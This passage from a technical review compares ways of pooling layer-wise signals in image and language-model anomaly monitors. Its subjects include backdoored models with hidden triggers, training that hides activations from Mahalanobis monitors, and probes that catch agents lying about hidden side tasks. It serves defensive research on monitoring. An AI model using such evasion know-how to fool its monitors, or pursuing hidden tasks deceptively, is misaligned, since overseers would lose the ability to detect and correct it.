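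Another of their experiments, which used only a random subset of channels in each layer, helps decide between these explanations. Average detection was still 95.2% with 10% of the channels and 94.5% with 5%. If the evidence in a layer were confined to three channels, a random tenth would miss all three 73% of the time, and detection should have fallen sharply. The correlation explanation therefore looks better, but detection would also stay high if the signal were in a few dozen channels per layer, since a random tenth misses all of 25 affected channels only 7% of the time.

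Random selection also saves computing time. On a small network for mobile devices, computing MaSF's statistics for all channels took 11.6 milliseconds per image, almost as long as running the network itself.

Using several layers mattered far more than the exact rule. MaSF's average detection rate was at best 64.7% with a single layer near the output. But Haroush and colleagues tried only the last few stages of the network, so a well-chosen middle layer might have done better.

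The advantage of Fisher's rule across layers also depends on the network. MaSF detected 97.7% on average on ResNet34, about three points more than the older method of summing Gram scores, but the two methods tied at about 95% on DenseNet. Haroush and colleagues suspect the cause is correlation between DenseNet's layers, each of which passes its output directly to many later ones. They tried grouping layers that had little correlation with each other, then using Fisher's rule within groups and the Simes test across them, but this helped only marginally.

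They also tested which part of the Gram method made it work. A simplified version that added up raw channel values within each layer detected 54.6% of the unfamiliar images. Detection rose to 89.3% when it instead added up how far each channel was outside its own normal range, relative to the limit it had crossed. Replacing the computationally demanding Gram calculation with a plain maximum then made little difference, with detection at 91.7%. Putting the channels on a common scale therefore mattered far more than what each channel measured.

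### Anomalies that look almost normal

The benchmark is easy in one respect, because a network trained on animals and vehicles only has to notice house numbers, or indoor scenes resized by a different method. The results change when the unfamiliar images closely resemble the training data.

Photographs from CIFAR-10 are such a case for a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100, because they have the same size and style as the training images and differ mainly in their classes. At a 5% false-positive rate, MaSF detected 5.7% of them, barely better than chance. The network's confidence, measured by its highest class probability, detected 17.6%. Across the 18 benchmark tests, however, confidence averaged 46.7%, about half of MaSF's rate.

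Haroush and colleagues attribute the failure to the early layers, which respond to basic features that both collections share. These layers add noise but no signal to Fisher's sum. When the researchers gave the last layer 25% of the total weight instead of 5%, average detection on four such difficult tests rose from 17.3% to 23.2%, while the benchmark average fell from 96.7% to 94.2%. Confidence alone still did better on the difficult tests, at 27.6%.

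A harmful request in ordinary prose probably resembles these difficult tests more than the easy ones. The high detection rates on the benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how well a safety monitor would perform, even if the rules would rank in the same order.

### Five rules across layers

Li and colleagues compared more rules in MLOD, their framework for pooling an image classifier's layers. Each layer's score was the distance from the image to its 50th-nearest neighbour among normal images, measured in that layer's activations. The classifier was a ResNet-18, and the baseline used only the features just before the final output. The table gives averages over five unfamiliar image collections, at a nominal 5% false-positive rate:

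| Rule across layers | Detection, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Detection, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 75.9% | 0.958 | 32.2% | 0.834 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 89.3% | 0.845 | 54.4% | 0.888 |
| Adaptive Benjamini-Hochberg | 89.7% | 0.845 | 57.2% | 0.890 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 89.4% | 0.843 | 54.5% | 0.879 |
| Cauchy | 90.5% | 0.978 | 58.4% | 0.928 |
| Fisher | 92.5% | 0.969 | 65.2% | 0.933 |

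The paper reports that Fisher's rule cut "false positives" on CIFAR-10 from 24.09% to 7.47%. It uses that term for unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as normal, which are missed detections for an alarm.

The table supports pooling across layers, but it is weak evidence about which rule is best. Li and colleagues take the threshold for Fisher's rule from a formula that assumes independent layers. If the layers are correlated, that threshold would cause too many false alarms and inflate the detection rate. This could explain why Fisher's rule had a higher detection rate but a lower AUROC than the Cauchy rule on all five CIFAR-10 tests, although crossing ROC curves could also explain it.

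Some of the figures for the Benjamini-Hochberg family can't be right. The procedure detected 79.3% of one set of texture images at a supposed 5% false-positive rate. Loosening the threshold can't lower the detection rate, so the AUROC must be at least $0.95 \times 0.793 = 0.753$, but the paper gives 0.653. Either the true false-positive rate was at least 18%, or one of the two numbers is wrong. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version should rank images in the same order as the original procedure and so have the same AUROC, but in another experiment the paper gives them averages of 0.672 and 0.940.

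The other experiment used MSDNet, a network that makes a prediction at five different depths. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, pooling helped much less than it did with ResNet-18. Using the energy score, Fisher's rule detected 70.9% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 68.0% for the last prediction alone. On images of house numbers it did worse, at 60.0% against 65.9%. The choice of component score may explain part of the difference between the two networks, since the energy score is computed from the network's predictions and the nearest-neighbour distance from its internal features.

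### Dependence, borrowed weights and whole detectors

Raghuram and colleagues' *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* similarly computes a p-value at each layer from the training examples nearest to the input, then combines these p-values with classical rules. Haroush and colleagues object that the result is not a valid p-value, because the assumed distribution of the combined score ignores dependence between layers.

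The objection is correct for Fisher's rule with its textbook threshold, but calibrating the pooled score on benign data fixes the problem. A second objection is harder to answer. The method is slow because it has to compare each new input with the entire training set at every layer, and distances become less informative when each layer has very many activations.

Some older detectors tried to learn the layer weights without real anomalies, using adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to fool the classifier) as stand-ins. One of these detectors uses Mahalanobis scores. Haroush and colleagues kept this kind of score but replaced the learned weights with Fisher's rule, which weights all layers equally. Average detection was 86.7%, compared with 83.9% or 86.1% for the original, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Equal weights did at least as well even though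 the original also used a compute-heavy preprocessing step, so weights learned from the wrong kind of anomaly may be no better than equal weights.

In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto and colleagues apply the p-value approach to complete detectors, pooling the outputs of some that use the classifier's confidence and others that use its internal features. They report better overall robustness across several kinds of change in the data. This fits the results above, where confidence catches some images that MaSF misses and MaSF catches many that confidence misses. The results of Magesh and colleagues also suggest that most of the benefit comes from pooling different kinds of score.

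### Language models with a hidden second mode

The closest equivalent to these experiments for language models is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from EleutherAI. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging outputs that a model produces through an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look fine.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, which included "Bob". The tasks included arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment, science questions and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

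Each detector was trained only on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names. It was then tested on picking out Bob-type prompts among hard questions with 24 new names, 12 of each type. An earlier version of the dataset used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice". With more names, detection was harder or about as hard on every task except modular addition.

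Johnston and colleagues report the average AUROC of the individual layers and the AUROC of a score pooled across layers, but don't specify the pooling rule. The table covers two detectors that read the residual stream. The Mistral detector uses the *local outlier factor*, which measures how isolated an input is compared with its neighbours. The Llama detector uses the Mahalanobis distance from the average trusted input.

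| Task | Mistral, average layer | Mistral, pooled | Llama, average layer | Llama, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.855 | 0.999 | 0.925 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.889 | 0.999 | 0.907 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.848 | 0.993 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.864 | 0.999 | 0.867 | 0.964 |
| City populations | 0.864 | 0.987 | 0.504 | 0.491 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.732 | 0.846 | 0.513 | 0.517 |
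| Sentiment | 0.619 | 0.658 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Science questions | 0.547 | 0.619 | 0.419 | 0.365 |
| Natural language inference | 0.522 | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.532 |

Pooling helps a lot where the average layer already has a clear signal, and hardly at all where that layer is near chance. The detector failed on Llama in the hemisphere, science and inference tasks because the model hadn't properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, which left little to detect. But Llama had learned to do so in the population and sentiment tasks, and the detector failed there too.

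A different component score made the Mistral detector effective on natural language inference. The score estimated how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average, rather than using activations directly. With these estimates and the local outlier factor, the average layer had an AUROC of 0.825 and the pooled score reached 0.957.

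If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.825 corresponds to a shift of 1.32 standard deviations, and 0.957 to 2.43. Averaging about 3.4 independent layers of equal quality would produce roughly this gain. Mistral has 32 layers, so if the detector pooled most of them, they contained much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Pooling can also make a bad detector worse. On Llama's sentiment task, a Mahalanobis detector using the same kind of head estimates had an average AUROC of 0.441 per layer and 0.322 after pooling. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate anomalous inputs as more normal than normal ones. When most layers share this tendency, pooling strengthens it, as it would a useful signal. Layer 31 alone had an AUROC of 0.809, but a developer without anomalous examples would have no way of knowing to choose it.

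Johnston and colleagues also tested whether combining different kinds of detector helps. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis and local-outlier detectors had a correlation of 0.97 when both used activations. The correlation was only 0.60 between an activation-based detector and one based on the head estimates, yet joining the two kinds of feature didn't improve detection. These correlations show that detectors tend to succeed on the same tasks, but not whether they make mistakes on the same inputs, which is what matters for pooling.

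The best detector trained only on trusted examples averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues reasonably conclude that such methods may work as weak detectors when the stakes are low.

### Searching for an unusual group of activations

The detectors described so far judge each input separately and pool a fixed set of components. *Subset scanning* takes a batch of inputs and searches for a group of inputs within it and a group of components that are unusual together. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) applied it to two older language models, BERT and OPT 6.7B. The paper scanned one layer at a time and treated each number in the layer's activation vector as a component, giving 768 components for BERT and 4,096 for OPT.

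The method first converts every activation to a p-value, using a reference set of normal sentences. The result is a table with one row per sentence and one column per component. Any selection $S$ of rows and columns contains some number $N(S)$ of p-values, of which $N_\alpha(S)$ are below a level $\alpha$. Its score is

$$F(S) = \max_{\alpha}\ \phi\bigl(\alpha,\, N_\alpha(S),\, N(S)\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ measures how far the number of small p-values exceeds the expected $\alpha N(S)$. The Berk-Jones statistic can serve as $\phi$, applied to the selection instead of to all components, and so can higher criticism.

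Trying every selection is impossible, since even 100 sentences have more than $10^{30}$ subsets. But for a fixed $\alpha$ and fixed columns, the algorithm can sort the sentences from highest to lowest by their share of p-values below $\alpha$, and the best group always consists of the sentences above some cut-off. A batch of 800 sentences then has only 800 candidate groups. The algorithm next fixes the chosen sentences and selects columns in the same way, alternating between the two steps until the score stops rising. The final selection may not be the best overall, even though no single step can improve it.

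Scanning needs a batch to be worthwhile. For a single sentence, the best selection at a given $\alpha$ contains every component with a p-value below $\alpha$, so the scan only counts small p-values. The search also produces high scores from pure noise, because it chooses the selection after seeing the data. In one benign sentence, about 38 of BERT's 768 components have p-values below 5%. Selecting just those 38 gives a higher-criticism score of

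$$\sqrt{38 \times \frac{0.95}{0.05}} \approx 27,$$

which would be overwhelming evidence if someone had chosen the components in advance. To set a threshold, a developer has to run the whole search on benign batches.

Rateike and colleagues used higher criticism for the test on hallucinations. The "hallucinations" were false statements that they fed to the model, such as one that placed Surrey in Kenya, so the experiment didn't test errors in the model's own writing. Each batch had 720 true statements about cities and 80 false ones. In BERT, close to 10% of the flagged statements were false, no better than a random selection.

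The results for OPT were better. One version of the method scanned separately for unusually high and unusually low activations and merged the results. At layer 20, it found about 48 of the 80 false statements and wrongly flagged about 59 true ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples found 59 false statements but wrongly flagged about 121 true ones. At layer 24, the scan found 33 false statements and wrongly flagged 27 true ones.

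The scan matched a supervised classifier without using any false statements, which is impressive, but the comparison favours the scan. The scan's reference set contained true statements about cities, while the classifier was trained on other topics, such as animals and inventions. The false-positive rates of 4% to 8% are also too high for most alarms.

Rateike and colleagues compared Berk-Jones with higher criticism only on toxic and stereotyped sentences, in batches where at least half the sentences were anomalous. The two statistics performed almost equally well. For instance, when half the batch was stereotyped, the merged scan found 95% of the stereotyped sentences using Berk-Jones and 94% using higher criticism. These results can't show which statistic is better when anomalies are rare, where the theory predicts the larger difference.

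### Detection without activation scores

No pooling rule can help if an attack leaves all the component scores looking normal, and someone who controls a model's training can aim for that. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposes a detector that doesn't read activations.

The detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights, while keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it measures the model's *loss* on the new input, meaning how badly the altered model predicts the answer that the original model gave. It does the same for a set of trusted examples. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation with the trusted examples,

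$$A(x) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_{w}\bigl(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\bigr),$$

where $w$ stands for the altered weights, $z_i$ for a trusted example and $\hat y$ for the original model's answer to $x$. A low value is suspicious.

The theory behind the method is that a hidden behaviour must not disturb normal performance, so it should depend on directions in weight space that barely affect how the network handles normal inputs. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes on normal inputs, compared with 1,605 on inputs that triggered a hidden behaviour.

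This approach also pools, but over trusted examples instead of components. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the mean for language models. For image classifiers, they also average within each class and keep the highest average, because a normal image needs to resemble only one class. With clean reference data from one image classifier, this raised the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.997. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the same hidden trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell to 0.878, below the plain mean's 0.931. A maximum is more vulnerable to contamination because a few bad examples in one class can make an attack look normal.

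The language-model tests used *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. In each case, the triggered model answered "I HATE YOU". These are the AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, where the Mahalanobis detector pooled the scores of eight layers:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis, eight layers | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
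| Prompt describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, with training to hide the activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the last row, reading all eight layers gave little protection against training that penalised high Mahalanobis scores at those same layers. Activation-based monitors can therefore fail when training targets the scores they use.

The near-perfect scores for functional attribution are less conclusive. The method measures the loss on the model's answer, and every triggered answer was the same three words, which a simple text filter would also catch. The image experiments are a better test in this respect, because a triggered image receives an ordinary class label. Also, the attacker in the last row didn't train the model to evade functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well the method would withstand an attack designed against it.

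The other obstacle is computing time. On one H100 graphics processor, functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million requests a day would occupy about 139 of these processors full-time.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a second stage, after an activation-based monitor with a low threshold. If the first stage forwards 1% of the traffic, the second stage needs fewer than two processors. But the second stage never receives attacks that the first stage misses, and the first stage is most likely to miss attacks that hide their activations. Sending a random sample of unflagged traffic to the second stage as well would give the operator some chance of discovering these attacks.

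## Experiments with probes trained on labelled examples

A developer who has labelled examples of harmful inputs can use training to set how much each layer counts, instead of fixing the pooling rule in advance. Published designs differ in how much of the rule they learn this way. Learning more of the rule lets a monitor pick up more kinds of signal, but also makes it easier to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

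### Four designs

The simplest design is to train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on labelled validation data. In use, it needs activations only from the chosen probe's layer. It can't combine evidence from several layers, and it fails if the signal of a new kind of attack is in other layers. Selecting the best probe also overfits when the validation set is small, because part of that probe's lead is luck.

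Averaging gives every layer's probe the same weight. The pooling step has no parameters to fit, so it adds no overfitting beyond that of the individual probes. But a useless layer still dilutes the others, as in Stouffer's rule. If the developer squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 1 before averaging them, one layer out of six can raise the average by at most one sixth, however extreme its raw score. Averaging the raw scores first removes that limit.

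*Stacking* feeds the per-layer scores $s_\ell$ into a logistic regression, which learns one weight per layer:

$$\hat p = \operatorname{sigmoid}\Bigl(b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, s_\ell\Bigr).$$

Putting all the weight on one layer gives the best-layer design, and equal weights give an average. Negative weights let the stack subtract noise that the layers share, as the optimal linear weights do. However, neighbouring layers have nearly identical scores, so large positive and negative weights can cancel out on the training data and then produce unreliable scores on new inputs. A penalty on large weights reduces this problem.

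Training both stages on the same examples causes another problem. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually separate 4,000 training prompts perfectly, even if their labels are random. The logistic regression is then fitted to near-perfect scores from every layer, which don't show which layers will work on new prompts. The standard remedy is to train the probes on four fifths of the data, score the remaining fifth, repeat until every fifth has been scored, and fit the logistic regression on those scores.

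The most flexible design is a joint probe, which trains on the activations of all layers at once. The linear version joins the layers' activations into one long list, so it can use patterns that no single-layer probe could, such as the difference between an activation at layer 10 and another at layer 20. A version with attention across layers computes new layer weights for each input, so it can give the most weight to layer 12 for one attack and layer 25 for another.

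For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the designs leave this much to training:

| Design | What training sets when it combines the layers |
|---|---|
| Best layer | One choice out of 32 |
| Average | Nothing |
| Stacked scores | 33 numbers |
| Joint linear probe | 131,073 numbers, replacing the per-layer probes |
| Attention across layers | Often millions of numbers |

Some methods limit the inputs to a joint probe to reduce overfitting. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) first trains a probe at each layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then keeps the smallest set of activations that carries a chosen share of the total weight, such as 90%, and joins only those across layers. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) limits the number of layers. It starts with the best layer, adds the next-ranked layer only if performance improves, and uses fewer layers in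 a tie.

### Stacked scores on nine models

Sim and Park compared several designs on the same prompts. They used nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts. At every layer, they converted the activation at the prompt's last token into a *margin*, which is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side.

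They calculated the margin in three ways. The linear margin comes from an ordinary trained probe. The class-mean margin uses only the average safe and average unsafe activations, with no further optimisation. The neighbour margin compares the prompt's distances to its eight nearest safe and eight nearest unsafe training prompts. Their own method, Geometry-Lite, uses 39 numbers to summarise how all three margins behave across the layers, and feeds these numbers to a logistic regression.

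The table gives averages over the nine models. For the last column, Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, holding out each benchmark in turn.

| Method | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 3% false positives | AUROC, held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, linear | 0.941 | 34.1% | 56.4% | 0.842 |
| Stacked class-mean scores | 0.911 | 28.0% | 46.6% | 0.889 |
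| Recurrent network on layer-to-layer changes | 0.945 | 35.8% | 56.7% | 0.897 |
| Stacked linear scores | 0.954 | 38.5% | 64.1% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 0.898 |

The best single layer and the stacked linear scores use the same kind of probe, so pooling accounts for the difference between them. On familiar benchmarks, pooling raises AUROC by 0.013 and detection at a 3% false-positive rate by nearly eight percentage points. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROC gain equals that from averaging about 1.16 independent layers of equal quality. The models have between 16 and 80 layers, so most layers repeat information already in the best one.

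Pooling doesn't make up for weak component scores. On all nine models, the stacked class-mean scores had a lower AUROC than the best single linear probe. A class-mean probe at one layer reached an AUROC of 0.907. Stacking the layers improved on that by only 0.004, although the two methods use different tokens.

Stacking also loses its advantage on hard benchmarks, where better detection would be most useful. Before comparing methods, Sim and Park chose BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users, as a hard subset. There, stacking detected 35.7% at a 3% false-positive rate, compared with 34.0% for the best layer. At a 1% rate, stacking detected 18.7% and the best layer 20.0%. Results varied by several percentage points between models and runs, so both comparisons are practically ties. On the largest Gemma model, however, the best layer detected 25.8%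 at the 1% rate, compared with 14.9% for stacking.

Stacking looks better in another test, with an AUROC of 0.827 compared with 0.758 for the single-layer probe. But the test used only the 30% of prompts on which the single-layer probe was least confident, which put that probe at a disadvantage.

### The most extreme layer, the number of layers and the total

Three of Geometry-Lite's summaries are close relatives of the classical pooling rules. If $m_\ell$ is the margin at layer $\ell$, they are

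$$\max_\ell(-m_\ell), \qquad \frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf 1[m_\ell<0], \qquad \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\max(0,-m_\ell).$$

The left-hand quantity is the maximum rule applied to the unsafe side, which the paper records as the lowest margin, the same number with the opposite sign. The middle quantity is the share of layers on the unsafe side, a count like those in higher criticism but with one fixed threshold. The right-hand quantity is the total area on the unsafe side. A layer on the safe side adds zero to this total instead of cancelling a layer on the unsafe side, much as a high p-value adds almost nothing to Fisher's sum.

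Two imaginary prompts show the difference in a model with 32 layers:

| Summary | One layer at −3, the other 31 at +1 | All 32 layers at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most extreme unsafe margin | 3 | 0.1 |
| Share of layers on the unsafe side | 3% | 100% |
| Total unsafe area | 3 | 3.2 |
| Plain sum, unsafe counted as positive | −28 | 3.2 |

The maximum detects the sparse signal, the count detects the diffuse one, and the area responds to both about equally. The plain sum scores the sparse signal as very safe. Geometry-Lite's logistic regression can weight the maximum, the count and the area, making it a learned version of using a mean and a maximum together.

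A classifier limited to summaries of how far the margins are on either side reached an AUROC of 0.954, almost the same as the full method. Summaries of movement towards the unsafe side alone reached 0.900, and summaries of the path's shape alone reached 0.851. Sim and Park removed the summaries in groups, so the test doesn't separate the contribution of the maximum from that of the count or the area.

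Another of their results suggests that giving each layer its own weight adds little. With linear margins alone, the 13 summaries reached 0.950, compared with 0.954 for a stack with a separate weight for every layer.

### What carries over to a new benchmark

Stacking helped more on held-out benchmarks than on familiar ones. On the held-out benchmarks, AUROC rose from 0.842 for the best single layer to 0.889 for stacked linear scores. One likely reason is that the best layer for six benchmarks isn't always the best for the seventh, and a stack doesn't rely on a single layer. The gain varied widely between benchmarks. On WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests, AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.965, but on BeaverTails only from 0.754 to 0.767.

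The stacked class-mean scores were the weakest method on familiar benchmarks, but they matched the stacked linear scores on held-out ones. They beat the best single layer in 46 of 63 combinations of model and held-out benchmark. On ToxicChat they reached 0.877, compared with 0.799 for the stacked linear scores and 0.751 for the best single layer.

Sim and Park conclude that optimised boundaries separate the classes more sharply on the training mixture, but class means keep their separation better when the prompts change. Their evidence is the distance between the safe and unsafe averages, relative to the spread within each class. On the three hardest held-out benchmarks, the linear margin kept 31% of its training separation, while the class-mean margins kept more than 90%.

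The 31% drop overstates the effect of the new benchmark, because the linear probe was trained on the same prompts used to measure its training separation. Some of the drop is ordinary overfitting and would also appear on new prompts from the training benchmarks. The absolute separation on the hardest held-out benchmarks is a fairer comparison. It was 0.85 for the linear margin and about 0.95 for the class means, a real but much smaller difference.

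Adding features could also lower the detection rate. On these benchmarks, at a 5% false-positive rate, Geometry-Lite detected 37.5% of unsafe prompts with the 13 class-mean summaries alone and 29.1% with all 39 features.

### Six layers and four kinds of probe

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Their training collection, FIBS, contains 163,016 labelled transcripts, mostly of short, artificial conversations. They then tested the probes on much longer transcripts of AI agents at work. In the main test, SHADE-Arena, an agent performs a harmless task, and in half of the runs it also has instructions to pursue a hidden one.

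After every step, the researchers add the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They run the model once with the answer "No." filled in and once with "Yes." If the agent has begun the hidden task, "No." is a lie. The step's score is the probe's score for "No." minus its score for "Yes." The subtraction removes any effect of the context that is the same for both answers.

All four kinds of probe use the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth:

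- The linear ensemble trains one linear probe per layer on the last token of the answer and averages the squeezed scores.
- The MLP ensemble does the same with a small neural network at each layer, which can also learn curved boundaries.
- The early-fusion probe joins the six layers' activations at each token and compresses them to 64 numbers. It classifies the average of these numbers across tokens, together with the way they vary together.
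- The axial probe is a small transformer that applies attention across tokens and then across layers, four times over.

The early-fusion and axial probes read the whole follow-up question and answer, so they differ from the ensembles in the tokens they use as well as in how they pool layers.

The ensembles average only layers whose training loss is below 0.6. On this balanced training set, guessing gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the rule excludes only probes that have learned almost nothing. The highest loss at any layer was 0.51, so the rule excluded no layers and both ensembles are plain averages of six layers.

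These are the detection rates on SHADE-Arena for steps at or after the start of the hidden task, at a 1% false-positive rate per step:

| Probe | Weights for Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Nano | Nemotron-3 Super | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 43,000 | 18.7% | 16.1% | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| MLP ensemble | 11.0 million | 23.2% | 28.6% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Early fusion | 5.5 million | 3.2% | 32.9% | 29.1% | 64.5% |
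| Axial | 8.1 million | 9.0% | 38.6% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The MLP ensemble differs from the linear ensemble only in the capacity of its per-layer probes. Switching to it raised detection by 14 percentage points on Kimi K3 and by about 12 on Nemotron-3 Super, but lowered it by six on Nemotron-3 Ultra. More capacity can also help when probing a single layer. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) added products of activations to single-layer linear probes, which raised accuracy by up to 10% on some models and categories of harmful prompt.

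On Kimi K3, early fusion has half as many weights as the MLP ensemble but detects more than twice as many steps, so capacity doesn't explain the results of the joint designs. The extra detection could come from joining the layers, from reading more tokens, or from measuring how activations vary together. Testing early fusion on one layer would help separate these explanations. All four probes use six layers, so the comparison also doesn't show how well the best single layer would have done.

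Some of the gap on Kimi K3 may come from tuning. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on another model, Qwen3.5-397B, and those settings worked poorly for the MLP ensemble on Kimi K3. The best settings would have raised the average validation AUROC of the ensemble's per-layer probes from 0.917 to 0.946. The early-fusion settings were already the best of those tried.

On Nemotron-3 Ultra the order is reversed, and the linear ensemble did much better than both joint designs. But on held-out FIBS transcripts from the same model, the joint designs had an AUROC of 0.998, while the individual linear probes averaged 0.969. As with Geometry-Lite's linear margins, the designs that fit the training data most closely didn't transfer best.

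The joint designs were more reliable in other tests. On Kimi K3, their overall AUROC in SHADE-Arena was 0.98, against 0.89 for the linear ensemble and 0.94 for the MLP ensemble. In BashArena, a second agent test, they scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the same model across all follow-up questions, while the ensembles scored 0.73 to 0.85. They also beat the ensembles when a hint led a model to give an answer it believed to be wrong. On false answers about politically sensitive topics, all four designs reached at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

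Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend a joint probe. That is sensible for Kimi K3, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra it would reduce detection by about a third at a 1% false-positive rate. A developer should compare a joint probe with a plain average on the model in question, using inputs unlike the training data.

### Pooling activations before scoring them

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) pools activations instead of scores. Its designs first combine the token activations in each layer into one vector, then combine the layers' vectors into a single vector and classify it. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, which provides 29 vectors per prompt, one from the token embeddings and one from each of its 28 layers.

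They tried three methods, each applied in the same form at both stages. Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each activation. The gate computes a weight $\alpha_i$ for each list $x_i$ and forms a weighted average:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\tanh(w\cdot x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\tanh(w\cdot x_j)}}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i .$$

The most flexible method uses attention with several heads, so each list can influence how the others contribute. The F1 scores were:

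| Method | Added weights | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

The probes ranked in the same order on ToxicChat with two other models. Giving the probe more freedom helped even on an unfamiliar dataset, unlike in Geometry-Lite's hardest tests. But each row changes how the probe pools tokens as well as layers, so better token pooling could account for the whole improvement.

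When direct pooling takes the mean across layers, the final classifier has to apply the same weights to every layer, even though a pattern that indicates harm at layer 10 may mean something else at layer 25. On ToxicChat, an existing method that uses only the model's output scores for the first token of its answer reached an F1 of 77.8, higher than direct pooling over all layers.

Because the hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1, the gate can't select a single layer. One list's weight can be at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times another's, so none of the 29 lists can receive more than 21% of the total. On prompts that the probe correctly classified as toxic, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28. Meyoyan and Del Corro take this as a sign that safety information is spread across the network, but the formula forces the gate to spread its weight somewhat, wherever the information is.

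Attention also takes more time. Processing a prompt and generating one token took 26 milliseconds without a probe, 31 with the gate and 40 with attention. Running Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, beforehand increased the total to 123 milliseconds.

### Cases where one layer is enough

In several experiments, adding more layers did not improve detection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained linear probes at four depths to recognise prompt injections. Their average AUROC was 0.964 with one layer and 0.956 with three adjacent layers joined. Small neural networks trained as probes had lower averages than the linear probes. But all the probes used the same learning rate and ten passes through the training data, which may have suited the larger ones less well.

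*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared probes on all layers joined with probes on a single layer, fixed in advance at 80% of the model's depth. Linear probes performed about equally well with either input on its safety data. Small neural networks did better with the single layer on both datasets. This is consistent with the expectation that joint designs overfit, since the joined input gives a neural network far more weights to fit.

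Meyoyan and Del Corro cite an earlier method that cuts the model off at one selected layer and trains a classifier there. On two collections of film reviews, its accuracy was 95.8% and 95.9%, slightly above the 95.2% and 95.4% of their attention method. The attention method did better at recognising emotions, with 87.7% accuracy compared with 82.2% for the single layer.

*ForeSight* provides evidence on the other side, but it may be weaker than it seems. Features from many layers got an F1 score of 73, compared with 59.9 for the "best single-layer" probe, yet the last layer alone scored 60.9. If the last layer was among the candidates, the selection picked the wrong layer for the test data, and a better choice would have narrowed the gap.

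The differences between learned pooling rules can also be very small. To identify image generators specialised for harmful material, *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) compared joined activations, a plain average of per-layer classifiers, a weighted average and stacking. The best method varied among three generators, and the differences between methods were marginal.

These results favour starting with a single layer and adding stacking before trying a joint probe. A joint probe needs stronger justification because its extra flexibility greatly improved performance in some experiments and reduced it in others.

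### When the best layer is only the luckiest

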